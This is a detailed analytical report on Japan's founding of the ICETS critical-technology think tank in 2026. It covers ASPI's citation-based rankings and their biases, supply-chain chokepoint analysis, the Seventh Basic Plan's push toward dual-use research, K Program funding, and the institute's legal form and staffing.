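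Japan's count of 60 papers also depends on how the analyst divides credit. ASPI splits each paper equally among its authors, then splits each author's share among that author's institutions. In a paper with five authors, a researcher who belongs to both a Tokyo university and a laboratory in country A earns Japan 10% of a paper. The 60 could represent 60 papers written entirely by authors in Japan or 120 papers with half their authors in Japan. If every country received full credit for each paper it took part in, Japan's count in the second case would be 120.

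ASPI does not use the sum of squares. It rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly, using two conditions:

- **High:** the leader has at least three times as much high-impact research as the second country, and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions.
- **Medium:** the leader has at least twice as much, and at least five of the top ten institutions.
- **Low:** everything else.

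Country A's ratio of 3.7 is large enough for a high risk rating, but the rating also depends on how many of the top ten institutions are in Country A. The risk would be high with eight, medium with seven, and low with four.

The rating can depend on how ASPI counts institutions. In 2024 ASPI split the University of California into its separate campuses and merged several American health institutes into one, and it acknowledges that such decisions involve judgement. If a country had one huge national academy, counting it as one institution or twenty could change the rating without any change in the research.

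In ASPI's latest results, for 2021 to 2025, China produced the most high-impact papers in 69 of the 74 technologies, and 41 technologies had a high monopoly risk, up from 33 in the previous update, according to *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. Japan was among the top five countries in three technologies, down from ten a decade earlier. The invented 55% share for country A is close to China's actual 51.7% share of high-impact papers on wide and ultrawide bandgap semiconductors, which are used in high-power electronics.

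The year-to-year changes deserve more caution than the overall picture. The previous update covered 2020 to 2024, so the two updates share four of their five years. Some of the eight additional high ratings may come from technologies that were already close to the threshold. Papers from 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, so a few citations can determine which of them rank in the top 10%.

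Outsiders cannot easily check this because ASPI lets them see only three of the 74 technologies for free, according to its FAQ page, *Research* (2026). ICETS could make its own work easier to check, at least where it uses public data.

### What do citations show?

According to Jerry Coughter's summary, ASPI counts only the 10% most cited papers of each year because it expects them to influence later technology and lead to patents and breakthroughs. ASPI also notes that dividing credit among authors better predicts who will win a Nobel Prize or join a prestigious academy. This supports the counting rule, but it concerns individual scientists and doesn't test whether a country with many highly cited battery papers will later make the best batteries.

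A more direct problem is that researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which raises the citation counts of large countries. *Paper Tiger?* (2024), by Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay, found that this tendency was strongest in China, and that correcting for it moved China to fourth place in overall citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

A correction of this kind could change the worked example considerably. Suppose that without the extra domestic citations, country A would have 400 of the 1,000 papers, and the other countries would divide the remaining 600 in the same proportions as before. Country B would have 200 and Japan 80. Country A's lead over country B would fall from 3.7 times to exactly twice, just enough for a medium rating.

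ASPI also calculates the H-index, another measure of highly cited work, and says the two measures usually show the same country leading. This is weak evidence against citation bias, because both measures use citations and would share it. However, China's lead is often so large that a moderate correction would leave it in first place, though the monopoly ratings are less secure than the rankings.

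Secret research is harder to correct for. ASPI has ranked Iran third for the past decade in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets submarines stay under water for weeks. Germany, Sweden and Japan have all operated submarines with such engines, so at least one of them must rank below Iran. This is probably because the companies and navies that know most about these engines have little reason to publish. ASPI's figures may still be a useful warning that Iran is interested in the technology, but they do not show that Iran builds better engines than Sweden.

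ASPI replies that it measures research effort, which indicates a country's future capability rather than its present one. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the tracker difficult to prove wrong. Japan fell from 7th to 13th in the world in highly cited papers between 2011–2013 and 2021–2023, according to the industry ministry. Yet the government's working group on critical technology areas wrote in November 2025 that Japan still held important chokepoints in semiconductor supply, together with the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Japanese companies may eventually lose these positions because of the decline in research, or their knowledge may never have been in the papers because it consists of recipes and experience inside factories. Paper counts cannot show which explanation is right, and the two call for very different policies.

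### Spotting a technology early

The measures so far describe fields that already have many papers. To spot a new field, an analyst looks for unusually fast growth. Suppose a cluster has 40 papers in 2023, 90 in 2024 and 200 in 2025. It more than doubles each year, whereas ASPI estimates that the world's scientific output doubles about every 15 years, or grows by roughly 5% a year. The analyst would then read some of the papers to find out whether the growth comes from a real advance, a new funding programme or a fashionable word.

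Small numbers of papers make early detection unreliable. In a field with 1,000 highly cited papers, a Japanese lead of 30 over the next country would probably be meaningful. In a new field with only 20 such papers, one productive laboratory could put its country in first place.

*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020), by Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and CSET's Dewey Murdick, tested a method for predicting which research clusters would grow exceptionally fast over the following three years. It compared hundreds of thousands of forecasts with what happened. The method beat the benchmarks of an American intelligence research programme in six of nine major fields of science.

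This is encouraging, but such a benchmark allows for many errors. For example, a system could flag 100 clusters, of which 30 take off, and miss another 20 that also take off. It would have found 60% of the fast-growing clusters, which may be very useful to an analyst with time to read, but a ministry that funded all 100 would have funded 70 that didn't take off. The test also covered only growth in papers, which is different from strategic importance.

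AI could help with much of the reading. A language model can sort papers by topic instead of keyword, read patents in Chinese or German, and pick out the materials and machines that papers mention. It could also compare a ministry's description of a problem with thousands of research summaries, which is close to how ministers wanted to match needs with technologies in 2020. The Cabinet Office cited advances in using AI to find new technologies as one reason for founding ICETS, but the reported announcement contains no figures on the accuracy of these methods.

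Language-model systems are harder to test than the older methods. An analyst can run a statistical formula on only the papers published before 2020 and see whether it predicts the growth that followed. But the training data of a language model trained in 2026 probably covers that growth, so if the model picks the right clusters from 2020, it may be reproducing that data rather than predicting.

A fair test has to use forecasts of events that have not happened yet. In 2027, ICETS could record predictions from its AI system, human experts and a simple growth formula, then compare their accuracy in 2030. The government's current project ends at about that time, so ministers would have the first good evidence when they decide whether to continue funding. Results after one year would be less reliable but better than none.

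### Following the inputs

Suppose the field where Japan has 6% of the papers concerns a new kind of power chip that can't be made without a very pure chemical. Japanese companies produce 90% of the chemical and one foreign company makes the rest, so the sum of squared shares is 0.82, far above the 0.34 for the research. Japan is a distant third by paper count, but nobody can make many of these chips without its suppliers.

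The count misses this because the chemical companies publish little and the chemical may be decades old. An analyst would find it by working backwards from the product, listing what goes into the chip, finding out who makes each part, and then doing the same for the suppliers' own suppliers. CSET has done this for advanced chips in its Supply Chain Explorer, which shows the main countries and companies at each stage.

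Whether a large market share makes a chokepoint depends on how long customers would be in trouble if supplies stopped. Suppose the chip factories use 100 tonnes of the chemical a month and have 300 tonnes in stock. If Japan stopped exporting, the foreign company might raise its output from 10 tonnes a month to 15. The factories would then take 85 tonnes a month from stock and run short after about three and a half months.

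If a new chemical plant takes two years to build, the shortage lasts about 20 months, but it lasts only two or three months if the factories can adapt their process to a different chemical in six. Japan's market share is 90% in both cases, but the chemical is a serious chokepoint only in the first. The analyst therefore needs to ask engineers about substitutes, which may be more useful than consulting another database.

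The next step is to look at what the Japanese companies themselves need. If they make the chemical from a mineral that only country A sells, country A could stop production in Japan, and Japan's position would be weaker than it looked. An analyst would need to examine both exports and imports to see that Japan is indispensable to buyers of the chemical but lacks autonomy in making it.

Data on supply chains are much worse than data on research papers. A single customs code can cover both the ordinary chemical and the pure version that chip factories need. Customs records also show where goods come from but not who owns the factory. Companies know their direct suppliers but often not the suppliers behind them, and they may not want to tell the government what they know. An Article 64 commission would help because ministries could pass on what companies have already reported to them.

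It is unclear how much of this ICETS will do, because the think tank planned at RIETI will apparently have the supply chain division that Jiji Press reported. If ICETS counts the papers on power chips and RIETI studies the chemical, somebody has to combine the results, or ministers could receive one report describing Japan as weak and another describing it as indispensable.

Waiting for a chokepoint to appear in trade figures risks acting too late. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues in *The critical in critical technologies* that countries compete for dominance and unequal dependence, and that dependence builds up over time until bans can no longer solve it. It cites ASPI's figures as evidence of China's growing lead. This is the best argument for studying research as well as trade, because research may give an earlier warning. But the reliability of that warning depends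 on how closely papers are linked to later production, which varies greatly by industry.

### From indicators to a list

Officials eventually have to turn all this into a list of technologies. In March 2026 the NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, a Japanese consulting firm, published an attempt in *令和７年度経済安全保障の確保に資する「新興技術」の動向等に係る調査研究*, a study on the Cabinet Office's website. The consultants divided technology into 15 groups and gave each a circle, a triangle or a cross on three questions:

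1. Is it new enough to replace existing systems?
2. Could it decide Japan's autonomy or indispensability, for instance as a chokepoint?
3. Is it gaining momentum in government strategies, investment and international standards?

Seven groups, including quantum technology and advanced manufacturing, received three circles and the top grade. The consultants relied partly on ASPI's tracker for the first two questions, so any bias in its citation counts carries over into the grades. For the third, they used the government's own innovation strategy among other sources. A technology could therefore score well because officials already considered it important, even though the study was meant to help them choose.

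Critical minerals and functional materials ranked 13th of the 15 groups. They received a circle for strategic importance but only triangles for novelty and momentum. That ranking is defensible in a search for emerging technologies, but older technologies can be equally dangerous chokepoints. Minerals are among the clearest cases of supply dependence, and an official who saw only the final grade could easily miss them.

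The consultants gave "intelligent control and robotics" the lowest grade, calling it an extension of existing technology. Four months earlier, the government's working group had put AI and advanced robots among the six areas it thought deserved the most support. In its 2026 update, ASPI raised its rating of the risk of a Chinese monopoly in advanced robotics from medium to high.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in scope. The consultants' robotics group covered remote operation in extreme conditions, robots that handle objects alongside people, and sturdy sensors, while the working group's area also included AI models. The three organisations also asked different questions, and the answers can differ because China can dominate a technology that isn't especially new. The consultants described their grades as a basis for discussion, not a decision on priorities, and ICETS should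 probably treat its own scores the same way.

The working group used different measures of Japan's strength for different fields. For fusion energy, it cited Japan's rank of fourth in papers in leading journals and second in international patent applications. For satellite navigation and remote sensing, it used the total number of papers, where Japan ranked around fifth. For AI in medical imaging, it used market share. Each figure may be correct, but a planner who can choose a different measure for each field can make almost any field look strong.

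A fixed set of measures for every field, like the one GRIPS suggested, would prevent this. Some fields would look worse than they are, especially those where companies keep their knowledge secret. Analysts could explain these cases next to the figures so that readers could judge whether the exception was justified.

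## 2026: science policy is tied more closely to national security

On 27 March 2026 the Cabinet adopted the Seventh Basic Plan, which covers fiscal 2026 to 2030. It is the first such plan to call for research on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). In 2020 ministers wanted a think tank to help with earthquakes and ageing infrastructure as well as hostile states, but by the time ICETS was set up, the policy it serves had moved a long way towards security.

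### From the Sixth plan to the Seventh

| | Sixth Basic Plan (2021) | Seventh Basic Plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research | no call for it | promote it, from basic research onwards |
| Priority technologies | separate strategies for AI, biotechnology, quantum technology, materials and other fields | 17 fields, six of them with extra support |
| Think tank | start in fiscal 2021, permanent organisation around fiscal 2023 | in operation within fiscal 2026 |
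| Government investment over five years | 30 trillion yen | 60 trillion yen |
| Public and private investment together | about 120 trillion yen | 180 trillion yen |

The Sixth plan listed the think tank among its targets for a resilient society. The Seventh deals with it in a chapter on linking science "organically" with national security, one of the plan's six main themes. The Seventh plan takes the term "national security" from the National Security Strategy of December 2022, which covers energy, food and foreign aid as well as defence, so a study of fertiliser would still fall within it. The government was revising that strategy in 2026. Cabinet Secretariat slides on the revision cite OECD data showing that Chinese companies get three to eight times as much state support as companies in OECD countries, which suggests that the pressure for state involvement in technology will continue.

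The plan's main argument for dual-use research is that civilian and military technology have become extremely hard to tell apart, and that money spent on either also advances the other. One of its examples is encryption. Quantum computers may break today's codes, so quantum communication matters for security as well as for science. The argument is stronger for basic research, when nobody knows yet what a sensor will be good for, than for technology that is close to use. Officials can recognise a missile engine, for example, even though the plan lists hypersonic technology under aviation and not under defence.

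The government exceeded its last investment target of 30 trillion yen, reaching 43.6 trillion, but that figure includes money in funds, such as the K Program, that will spend it only during the Seventh plan. Public and private investment together reached 86.3 trillion yen in the first four years of the Sixth plan, and the government expects to miss the combined target of 120 trillion.

### Seventeen priorities, then six

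The 17 fields range from shipbuilding and aviation to medicine, materials and defence equipment, and include food technology and warehouse management systems. Ministries will steer their more flexible research budgets towards these fields, and the government can revise the list as technology changes. The planners say they combined the state's needs with what researchers find promising. But according to the council's draft strategy of July 2026, the list takes full account of the 17 sectors in the government's growth strategy. The matching number suggests that industrial policy had the larger influence.

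Six of the 17 fields get more help: AI and advanced robots, quantum technology, semiconductors and communications, biotechnology and healthcare, fusion energy, and space. The package includes a new category of research tax credit, with a high rate for companies that work with certified university centres. The government also promises support for training, start-ups, patents and technical standards. It intends to keep these six fields for the full five years so that companies and universities can plan.

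A third list, which the government's expert panel finished in January 2026, covers the technology areas that matter for economic security. Officials want to use it when deciding which research programmes need protection against leaks and what should follow the K Program. Storage batteries are among the 17 fields but not the six, so a battery researcher may have to check all three lists to find out how important the government considers batteries.

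The plan extends ICETS's role beyond the K Program, because the government will use its recommendations when it reviews the priority fields. ICETS will probably have more effect on the list of 17, which the government can change at any time, than on the six, which it has promised to leave alone unless circumstances change sharply. But the government still needs advice on how to divide money within the six. "Quantum", for example, covers computers, communication, materials and sensors.

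### Laboratories off campus

In the March plan, the government promised only to consider new research bases for dual-use work, but it went further in its yearly strategy. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan’s strategy draft urges creation of hubs of industry, government, academia* (2026) reported on 1 July that the government planned dual-use centres at national research institutes such as Riken and the National Institute for Materials Science by fiscal 2030. Researchers from universities and companies would work there on AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. For defence technology, the government was considering separate sites outside universities, with strong protection against cyberattacks and leaks.

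The version of the strategy that went to the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation on 10 July kept the target date, but only as "around" fiscal 2030. It also committed the government to *work on* secure facilities for defence research at universities and national institutes, which is firmer wording than in March. The council adopted the strategy that day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. On 21 July the Cabinet repeated the aim in its annual economic policy guidelines, which promise to build up defence research at national institutes and universities so that Japan can adopt the latest technology quickly, as quoted in *大学に軍事研究所* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata.

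Security is still a small part of the strategy, with a chapter of about three pages in a document of more than 80. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi talked about university funding, tax breaks and start-ups in her remarks to the council, as published by her office, and did not mention defence or dual-use research.

"Off campus" means a professor keeps her university post but does sensitive work at another site, where guards and computer security limit who sees what. Her colleagues and students can keep working in an open laboratory.

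The Cabinet Office used the term "off campus" differently for ICETS in its March 2025 slides. It was then considering a centre inside a university, modelled on the research centres that American universities and companies run for the US federal government. "Off campus" meant that the Cabinet Office would lead on the centre's governance and security, so that a change of university policy could not disrupt its work. ICETS became a separate association instead, and it is not one of the planned defence laboratories.

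### The K Program's next stage

The K Program, the 500-billion-yen fund whose technologies ICETS is supposed to help choose, has run projects since May 2023. By August 2026, officials had checked 38 of its 43 research plans and judged them largely on track, according to 日本時事新聞's *経済安保の技術育成「K Program」、ビジョン2.0へ第14回会議* (2026).

The grades from NEDO, the agency that manages half of the fund, are more informative. Three plans received an A: digital methods for developing and building aircraft, next-generation batteries, and hybrid clouds. Six received a B, including cyber defence and the analysis of disinformation. Satellite networks and a product to stop bleeding in emergencies got a C. The only D went to a project, since ended, that measured wind along the flight paths of small drones. Tracking ships by satellite, which GRIPS had recommended during the think tank's trial, got a B. One grade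 is weak evidence of the quality of GRIPS's advice, but ICETS could learn a lot by comparing such grades with what advisers said beforehand.

On 1 October 2026 officials presented their ideas for the next stage, "Vision 2.0". They want to choose technologies from an overview of the whole field, including Japan's strengths, its dependence on others and the support that other programmes already provide. They also want to start research sooner, change goals more easily and stop projects that fail. As examples, they described three types of project:

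- large national projects, for technologies that are vital to the country's strategy;
- projects whose funding grows in stages as a product gets closer to the market;
- exploratory projects, in which the state sets a problem and pays several teams to work on it in parallel.

The exploratory type suits uncertain technologies best. If nobody knows whether light or sound is the better way to send data under water, the state can fund both and drop one later. This costs more at first, but ministers do not have to choose a technology in advance. This approach also makes a think tank's work easier, since describing a problem well requires less foresight than naming the technology that will solve it.

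The timetable is awkward for ICETS. Officials want to use think tanks' knowledge in the selection, but they appointed an advisory board of 27 experts on 1 October, before ICETS existed. The K Program's council discussed Vision 2.0 on 12 November and was due to meet again in mid-December. Ministers are to adopt the new vision in 2027, after the National Security Council discusses it. With ten staff, ICETS can comment on a list in that time but can hardly do much original research for it.

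The day after the November meeting, outside experts examined JST's half of the fund as part of the government's autumn spending review. JST had received 250 billion yen and had committed 166.3 billion by March 2026. About 82 billion yen had no recipient yet, including 5.3 billion that JST expected to award during the current fiscal year. The reviewers concluded that money not awarded as planned after a certain period should "promptly" go back to the treasury. They added that holding idle money has a cost now that interest rates are no longer close to zero.

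The 82 billion yen is much less than the fund's balance, because JST pays for projects over several years. JST's *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表2021に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高等の公表* (2026) gives a balance of 220.6 billion yen at the end of December 2025, after spending of 7.2 billion in that quarter. Most of this money is already committed to projects. A large balance is normal for a research fund, so it would be unfair to judge JST on that figure alone.

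The uncommitted third is harder to defend, since much of the money dates from the fiscal 2021 budget. The reviewers also criticised the programme's targets. One was a "100% achievement rate" and another equalled the number of research plans, so neither could help officials decide where to move money. The reviewers asked the ministries to publish the criteria for changing or stopping a project, and to show that any new money needs to go into a fund.

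These are recommendations, and they cover only JST's half. But they come as officials are designing large national projects that would presumably need more money. At the K Program's average, 82 billion yen would pay for about eight technologies, and it is about 500 times the value of the contract to set up ICETS. The published figures do not show whether the money is idle because procedures were slow or because too few good teams applied. If too few good teams applied, ICETS could help immediately by checking, before a technology goes on the list, how many Japanese laboratories and companies can work on it.

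### Other advisers on the same questions

The general economic security think tank at RIETI is supposed to open in the same fiscal year as ICETS. In slides on the amended law, the Cabinet Office has suggested three subjects for the think tank. On supply chains, its analysts would go beyond bilateral trade figures and study what happens if a sea route closes or an exporter imposes controls, including how buyers would look for substitutes. On infrastructure, they would examine how a failure in one sector spreads to another and write scenarios for exercises with companies and local governments. The third subject, advanced technology, overlaps with ICETS's work.

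A draft guideline from the Cabinet Secretariat says the prime minister's research on economic security, part of which RIETI will carry out, should complement the work of ministries, universities and private institutes. The Cabinet Office's December 2025 paper on the winning bid says ICETS must cooperate with the general think tank. If the two merge later, the Seventh plan calls for the new institution to use ICETS's technical knowledge and training. In the meantime, it would be sensible for RIETI to build on ICETS's technical analysis instead of doing its own.

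Personal contacts may help with this. Those listed in the minutes of an expert meeting on the guideline include Atsushi Sunami, who chaired the 2021 working group on the think tank; Toshiya Watanabe, a vice-president of Science Tokyo, one of ICETS's founders; and Yoichiro Matsumoto, who chairs the K Program's council. Members welcomed the plan to put the think tank inside RIETI.

The two institutes may differ most over publishing. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the first meeting on the guideline, in July 2026, one comment was that the draft could appear to let researchers publish for personal fame. Another was that good careers and pay were necessary to attract talented people. ICETS depends on universities for its staff, so it has more to lose than the other institute from being strict about publishing.

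In June 2025 the defence ministry set up a Defense Science and Technology Board, whose members include specialists in AI, space, materials and biotechnology, according to the education ministry (文部科学省, 2026). The board advises the defence minister on technical problems and on strategies for each field, helps the ministry find contacts in universities, and prepares reports on trends in science. Its chair is also the minister's scientific adviser. Since October 2024 the ministry's procurement agency has had a research institute, the Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute, which funds and manages ambitious research projects.

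The defence bodies differ from ICETS mainly in whom they serve. If someone developed a new underwater sensor, for example, the board could tell the defence minister whether the fleet could use it, and the defence institute could pay for a prototype. RIETI would find out who makes the parts. ICETS would compare Japanese research with foreign work and advise on civilian funding. All four might interview the same few professors, and the published plans don't name anyone to coordinate this.

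### The dispute over universities

Japanese academics have long been wary of military research. The Science Council of Japan, the national academy, rejected it in statements in 1950 and 1967 and reaffirmed both statements in 2017. The council objected especially to a defence ministry grant programme in which officials could intervene heavily in the research, and it urged universities to check the source of research funds before accepting them. But in 2022 the council's president told the science minister that research could no longer be neatly divided into dual-use and other work. The government says much the same in the Seventh plan.

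The off-campus plan has drawn new criticism. In *研究の自由と透明性は保てるのか*, the science journalist Momoko Suda (2026) asked whether research could stay free and transparent under the plan. An editorial in Shimbun Akahata called military research institutes at universities an outrage that would destroy the foundations of scholarship.

The government responds that separate sites let the rest of the university stay open, and that Japan needs good research security if its scientists are to work with foreign partners on equal terms. It also wants researchers to be able to join the defence ministry's basic research "without hesitation", and promises to explain the programmes to the organisations concerned.

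Separate sites address concerns about guards and background checks on campus well, but they make research less transparent, because colleagues and the public will know even less about work done at another institution. A doctoral student who spends three years there may also be unable to publish her thesis. The Cabinet Office recognised this problem in its March 2025 slides, where it said that researchers on secret projects may need to be evaluated differently. Moving the work also does little to address the objection that universities should not help to build weapons.

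Money may matter more than any of these arguments. Spending on university research in Japan has hardly grown since 2000, and academics spend only about a third of their working time on research. A professor who has no other way to fund her laboratory may take defence money, but her consent is then less free than it seems. The government has promised to expand ordinary research grants and university funding substantially, and Takaichi spoke of effectively doubling research funding. Researchers will find it much easier to refuse security work if that money arrives. The critics will have a stronger case if only the security budget grows.

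The public had only two weeks in February 2026 to comment on the draft plan, and the government published the results of the consultation on the day the Cabinet adopted the plan, according to the Cabinet Office's page on it.

Suda and Akahata were criticising the wider policy, while legislators and the expert panel have mostly worried that ICETS will duplicate RIETI's work. ICETS does not develop weapons, and an academic can reasonably work there while opposing military laboratories at her own university. The complaint about secrecy applies to ICETS because its analysts are limited in what they can publish, but the moral objection applies less directly. 日本時事新聞 reported that the Cabinet Office wants critical technologies analysed for their dual-use potential, among other things. ICETS's advice will also help decide which research gets security funding, so people who reject all military research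 have reason enough not to work there.

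## October and November 2026: the institute is founded

The founders of ICETS applied to register it on 27 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office announced it on 17 November. At a press conference that day, the science minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, said that the office's contractors had reported finishing the application and that the institute had been formally established as of 27 October. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the announcement and the press conference.

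In the Seventh Basic Plan, the government had promised that the think tank would be operating by the end of March 2027, so registering it was not enough. On 17 November, with about four and a half months left, the Cabinet Office said that ICETS still had to arrange its organisation and working conditions before it could start in earnest. The promise is still easy to keep, because a few analysts working on one study would probably count as operating.

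### A company chairman and a technology analyst

Hiroyuki Ogawa, the chairman of Komatsu and its president from 2019 to 2025, chairs ICETS. Komatsu is best known for excavators and driverless mining trucks, but its group has long included Gigaphoton, which makes the lasers that chip factories use to print circuits and has only one major competitor. Ogawa therefore has experience supplying a chokepoint technology, which few science officials have.

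This is also a possible conflict of interest, because ICETS may well advise the government on chipmaking equipment. Ogawa could stay out of such studies, but the government has not said whether ICETS has a rule on this.

The director is Tomohiro Nakayama. He is very probably the man of that name who sat on the 2020 working group that designed the think tank. The Cabinet Office's list of members gives that man's job as head of planning at CRDS, JST's analysis centre. 日本時事新聞 writes the director's name with the same four characters as the list but doesn't mention his career, so the identification rests on the matching name and subject. Two people with the same name are unlikely in such a small field.

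If so, ICETS has a director who knows how an existing government analysis centre works and who helped write the think tank's original requirements as part of a seven-member group. Another member, Junichi Nishiyama, was a research adviser at the Institute for Future Engineering, which is now one of ICETS's founders. People from that group understand the design better than newcomers would, but they are also less likely to ask whether CRDS could have done the job.

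It is not clear how Ogawa and Nakayama will divide the work. Ogawa's title (理事長) normally belongs to the head of an association's board, which is legally responsible for the association. The law on associations does not provide for Nakayama's office (所長), so his powers depend on ICETS's own rules. Presumably Nakayama runs the research, while Ogawa, who still has a job at Komatsu, deals with the board, ministers and companies. The winning plan of 2025 explained how the government and the contractors would discuss candidates for director but did not mention a chair.

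### What ICETS is supposed to do

The Cabinet Office announced three functions, which ICETS is to carry out together:

- **Analysis and policy advice.** ICETS will follow research in Japan and abroad on the core technologies of important fields, and on technologies that could become chokepoints in supply chains. It will use AI to look for early signs of change. The results are meant to help the government decide what research to pay for.
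- **Training.** ICETS will do joint research with universities and research institutes and help to develop courses and a degree programme, so that Japan has more specialists in critical technologies and economic security.
- **Networking.** ICETS will widen its contacts in industry, universities and government, and collect information through them. In the winning plan, the contractors also promised to hold a public-private forum on advanced technology.

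These are essentially the functions that the working group proposed in 2021, despite two changes of legal form and a new law since then. The working group wanted the analysis to begin with a ministry's problem, but it now appears to begin with the technologies, judging by 日本時事新聞's description of the November notice.

That could be a mistake, because GRIPS got its most usable recommendations from studies that began with a need. The contractors promised to take account of what the government wants analysed, but a ministry that asks for a report on quantum sensors has already chosen the technology. ICETS would learn more by asking what the ministry wants to detect.

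### Why now?

The Cabinet Office cited geopolitical change as the background to the founding. It said that science policy now matters for economic and national security as well as for growth and competitiveness. Analysts therefore have to consider factors such as how easily someone could turn a technology to other uses, who dominates its supply chain, and who influences its technical standards.

The satellite system for tracking ships that GRIPS recommended in 2022 shows why ICETS has to study a technology from more than one angle. Both the coast guard and a navy could use the system. A single foreign company might make a part that every receiver needs. If engineers from another country wrote most of the international standard, manufacturers there could have products ready before Japanese manufacturers did. Counts of research papers would reveal little about these issues, so ICETS will need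 engineers, trade data and people who attend standards meetings.

The office also pointed to better methods of finding new technologies by using AI to analyse large amounts of data.

These are good reasons for the government to want analysis, but most of them do little to explain why it founded an institute in 2026. Ministers were already worried about leaks to foreign militaries in 2020 and about supply chains by 2022. The argument about AI is newer, but CRDS could use the same methods. Furukawa's simpler explanation, given at his press conference, was that the Basic Plan required the institute to start operating within the fiscal year.

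Furukawa had little to do with the preparations. He took office on 17 September, exactly two months before the announcement, according to his law firm, TMI. He is also digital minister and responsible for AI and cybersecurity policy, so he could use ICETS's advice in several of his jobs. His "core think tank" remark is the only assessment of ICETS in the two news reports on the founding, 日本時事新聞 and Jiji Press's *Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech*, and neither quotes anyone outside the government.

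### Three legal forms in three and a half years

In April 2023 the Cabinet Office wanted a statutory corporation, mainly for secrecy and government control. The plan that won the tender in 2025 was for a general incorporated foundation (一般財団法人), which would later apply for public-interest status. The founders instead registered a general incorporated association (一般社団法人).

Foundations and associations are both private non-profit bodies under the same law of 2006. A foundation is built around an endowment, and an association around its members. The three forms compare as follows:

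| | Statutory corporation (2023 design) | General incorporated foundation (2025 plan) | General incorporated association (ICETS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it comes into being | the Diet passes a law | founders give at least 3 million yen, adopt articles and register | at least two members adopt articles and register; no endowment |
| Who controls the board | the government has a say in appointing and dismissing officers | councillors elect board members and can dismiss them only for misconduct, neglect or incapacity | members elect board members and can dismiss them at any time |
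| Secrecy | the law can put all staff under a duty with penalties | contracts; a duty with penalties for Article 64 work | contracts; a duty with penalties for Article 64 work |
| Speed | slow, because officials have to draft a bill and get it passed | weeks, once the founders have agreed and have the money | weeks, once the founders have agreed |

Setting up the institute as a private body was not especially fast. Registration came more than eight months after the contract was signed in February 2026, and three and a half years after the 2023 design. That would have been enough time to pass a bill. In June 2026 the Diet did pass one that prepared for the other think tank, at RIETI, although RIETI already existed.

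The government has published no reason for giving up the statutory corporation. 日本時事新聞 reported that the November notice did not explain the choice of an association over a foundation. The 3 million yen endowment needed for a foundation was probably not the obstacle, because it is less than 2% of the contract's value. An association may have suited three organisations that wanted to run the institute together. It can also admit new members later, such as another university or a company.

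The foundation planned in 2025 would have made the institute more independent by giving its leaders more protection from its founders. If the three founders are the only members of ICETS, which nobody has confirmed, each has one vote unless the articles say otherwise, so any two of them could remove a board member whose decisions they disliked. In a foundation, they would have had to persuade the councillors that the person had neglected a duty or was unfit.

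### Does an association meet the 2023 requirements?

The Cabinet Office had four requirements in 2023, and an association clearly meets two of them. ICETS can set its own salaries and offer whatever contracts it likes, as long as it has the money. It can also run its own projects and work for other clients. It is freer to take outside work than the office intended, because a statutory corporation would have needed the government's consent. The Cabinet Office could still limit such work through its contract with the founders.

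Another requirement was government influence over the organisation. This now depends on that contract, the steering board and state funding rather than on a law, which may be enough while the state pays for nearly everything. If ICETS found other clients and the contract ended, the government would have no automatic right to be consulted about the next director.

The remaining requirement was public standing, so that ICETS could keep secrets and others would trust it with them. An association does not meet this requirement. Despite its name, the "public-interest" status in the 2025 plan would not make ICETS a public body or put its staff under a duty of secrecy. The status mainly brings closer supervision and tax advantages for donors.

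ICETS can partly make up for this in two ways:

1. It can write confidentiality into its employment contracts. It could then dismiss an analyst who talked, or sue for damages, but she would not be committing a crime merely by breaking the contract.
2. The prime minister can commission research from ICETS under Article 64, which would bring that research under the Act's duty of secrecy.

Together these would cover most of the work for the Japanese government. They are less suited to closed talks with foreign governments, although a foreign official might be satisfied if the analyst had a security clearance.

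Because ICETS is a private association, it is not covered by Japan's disclosure laws, which apply to ministries, national universities and many statutory corporations. This has attracted little attention, though the office worried in 2023 about how the think tank would deal with freedom of information requests. A journalist can ask the Cabinet Office for a report that ICETS has delivered to it, and officials can black out the sensitive parts, but she has no right to request drafts or board minutes from ICETS. This makes secrets easier to keep, but also makes it harder to find out whether a ministry had a conclusion changed.

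### Ten people

ICETS starts with a staff of ten, according to Jiji Press. The figure is not in the Cabinet Office's notice and may come from the briefing officials gave reporters after the press conference.

The founders plan to have more than 100 people in fiscal 2029. To grow from ten people to 100 by the end of that year, ICETS would have to add a little over two a month, assuming nobody leaves. That is feasible if most of the recruits keep another job, but much harder if they are full-time analysts. It is unknown whether all of the first ten are full-time. Ten is a modest result given that the contractors had planned to put special effort into recruitment during the preparations, but few people would resign from a good job to join an institute that did not legally exist yet.

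Not all ten will be analysts. The Cabinet Office called a proper administrative department indispensable in its 2023 design. If three people handle management, accounts and computer security, seven are left for research. If a thorough study of one technology takes two analysts four months, they could finish about ten a year, and would need almost five years to examine each of the K Program's 51 technologies once.

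The office also wanted the think tank to do its core analysis itself. For the first few years, ICETS will probably have to either rely on university researchers for much of that analysis or study very few questions. The second option seems better, because a few good studies would show ministries what the institute can do and might help it recruit.

ICETS should be able to build on earlier work, because the 2023 design called for the new organisation to receive the results of the trial and the preparatory work, including intellectual property and contacts abroad. These would include GRIPS's surveys and the data and manual from Boston Consulting Group and CRDS. The two reports on the founding do not mention a handover.

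### What has not been published

日本時事新聞 reports that the notice contains no budget. Ten salaries of 10 million yen would total 100 million yen a year, well within what the government has spent on the project before.

The government and the founders have also left these points open:

- **Research agenda.** AI and quantum technology are the only fields that the announcement singles out. There is no list of first studies, and no date for a first report.
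- **Publication policy.** The Cabinet Office asked for one in 2023. It would show whether ICETS can publish a finding that a ministry dislikes.
- **Members and board.** Apart from the chair and the director, nobody has been named. The articles of association would show who can vote and how the members can remove the leadership.
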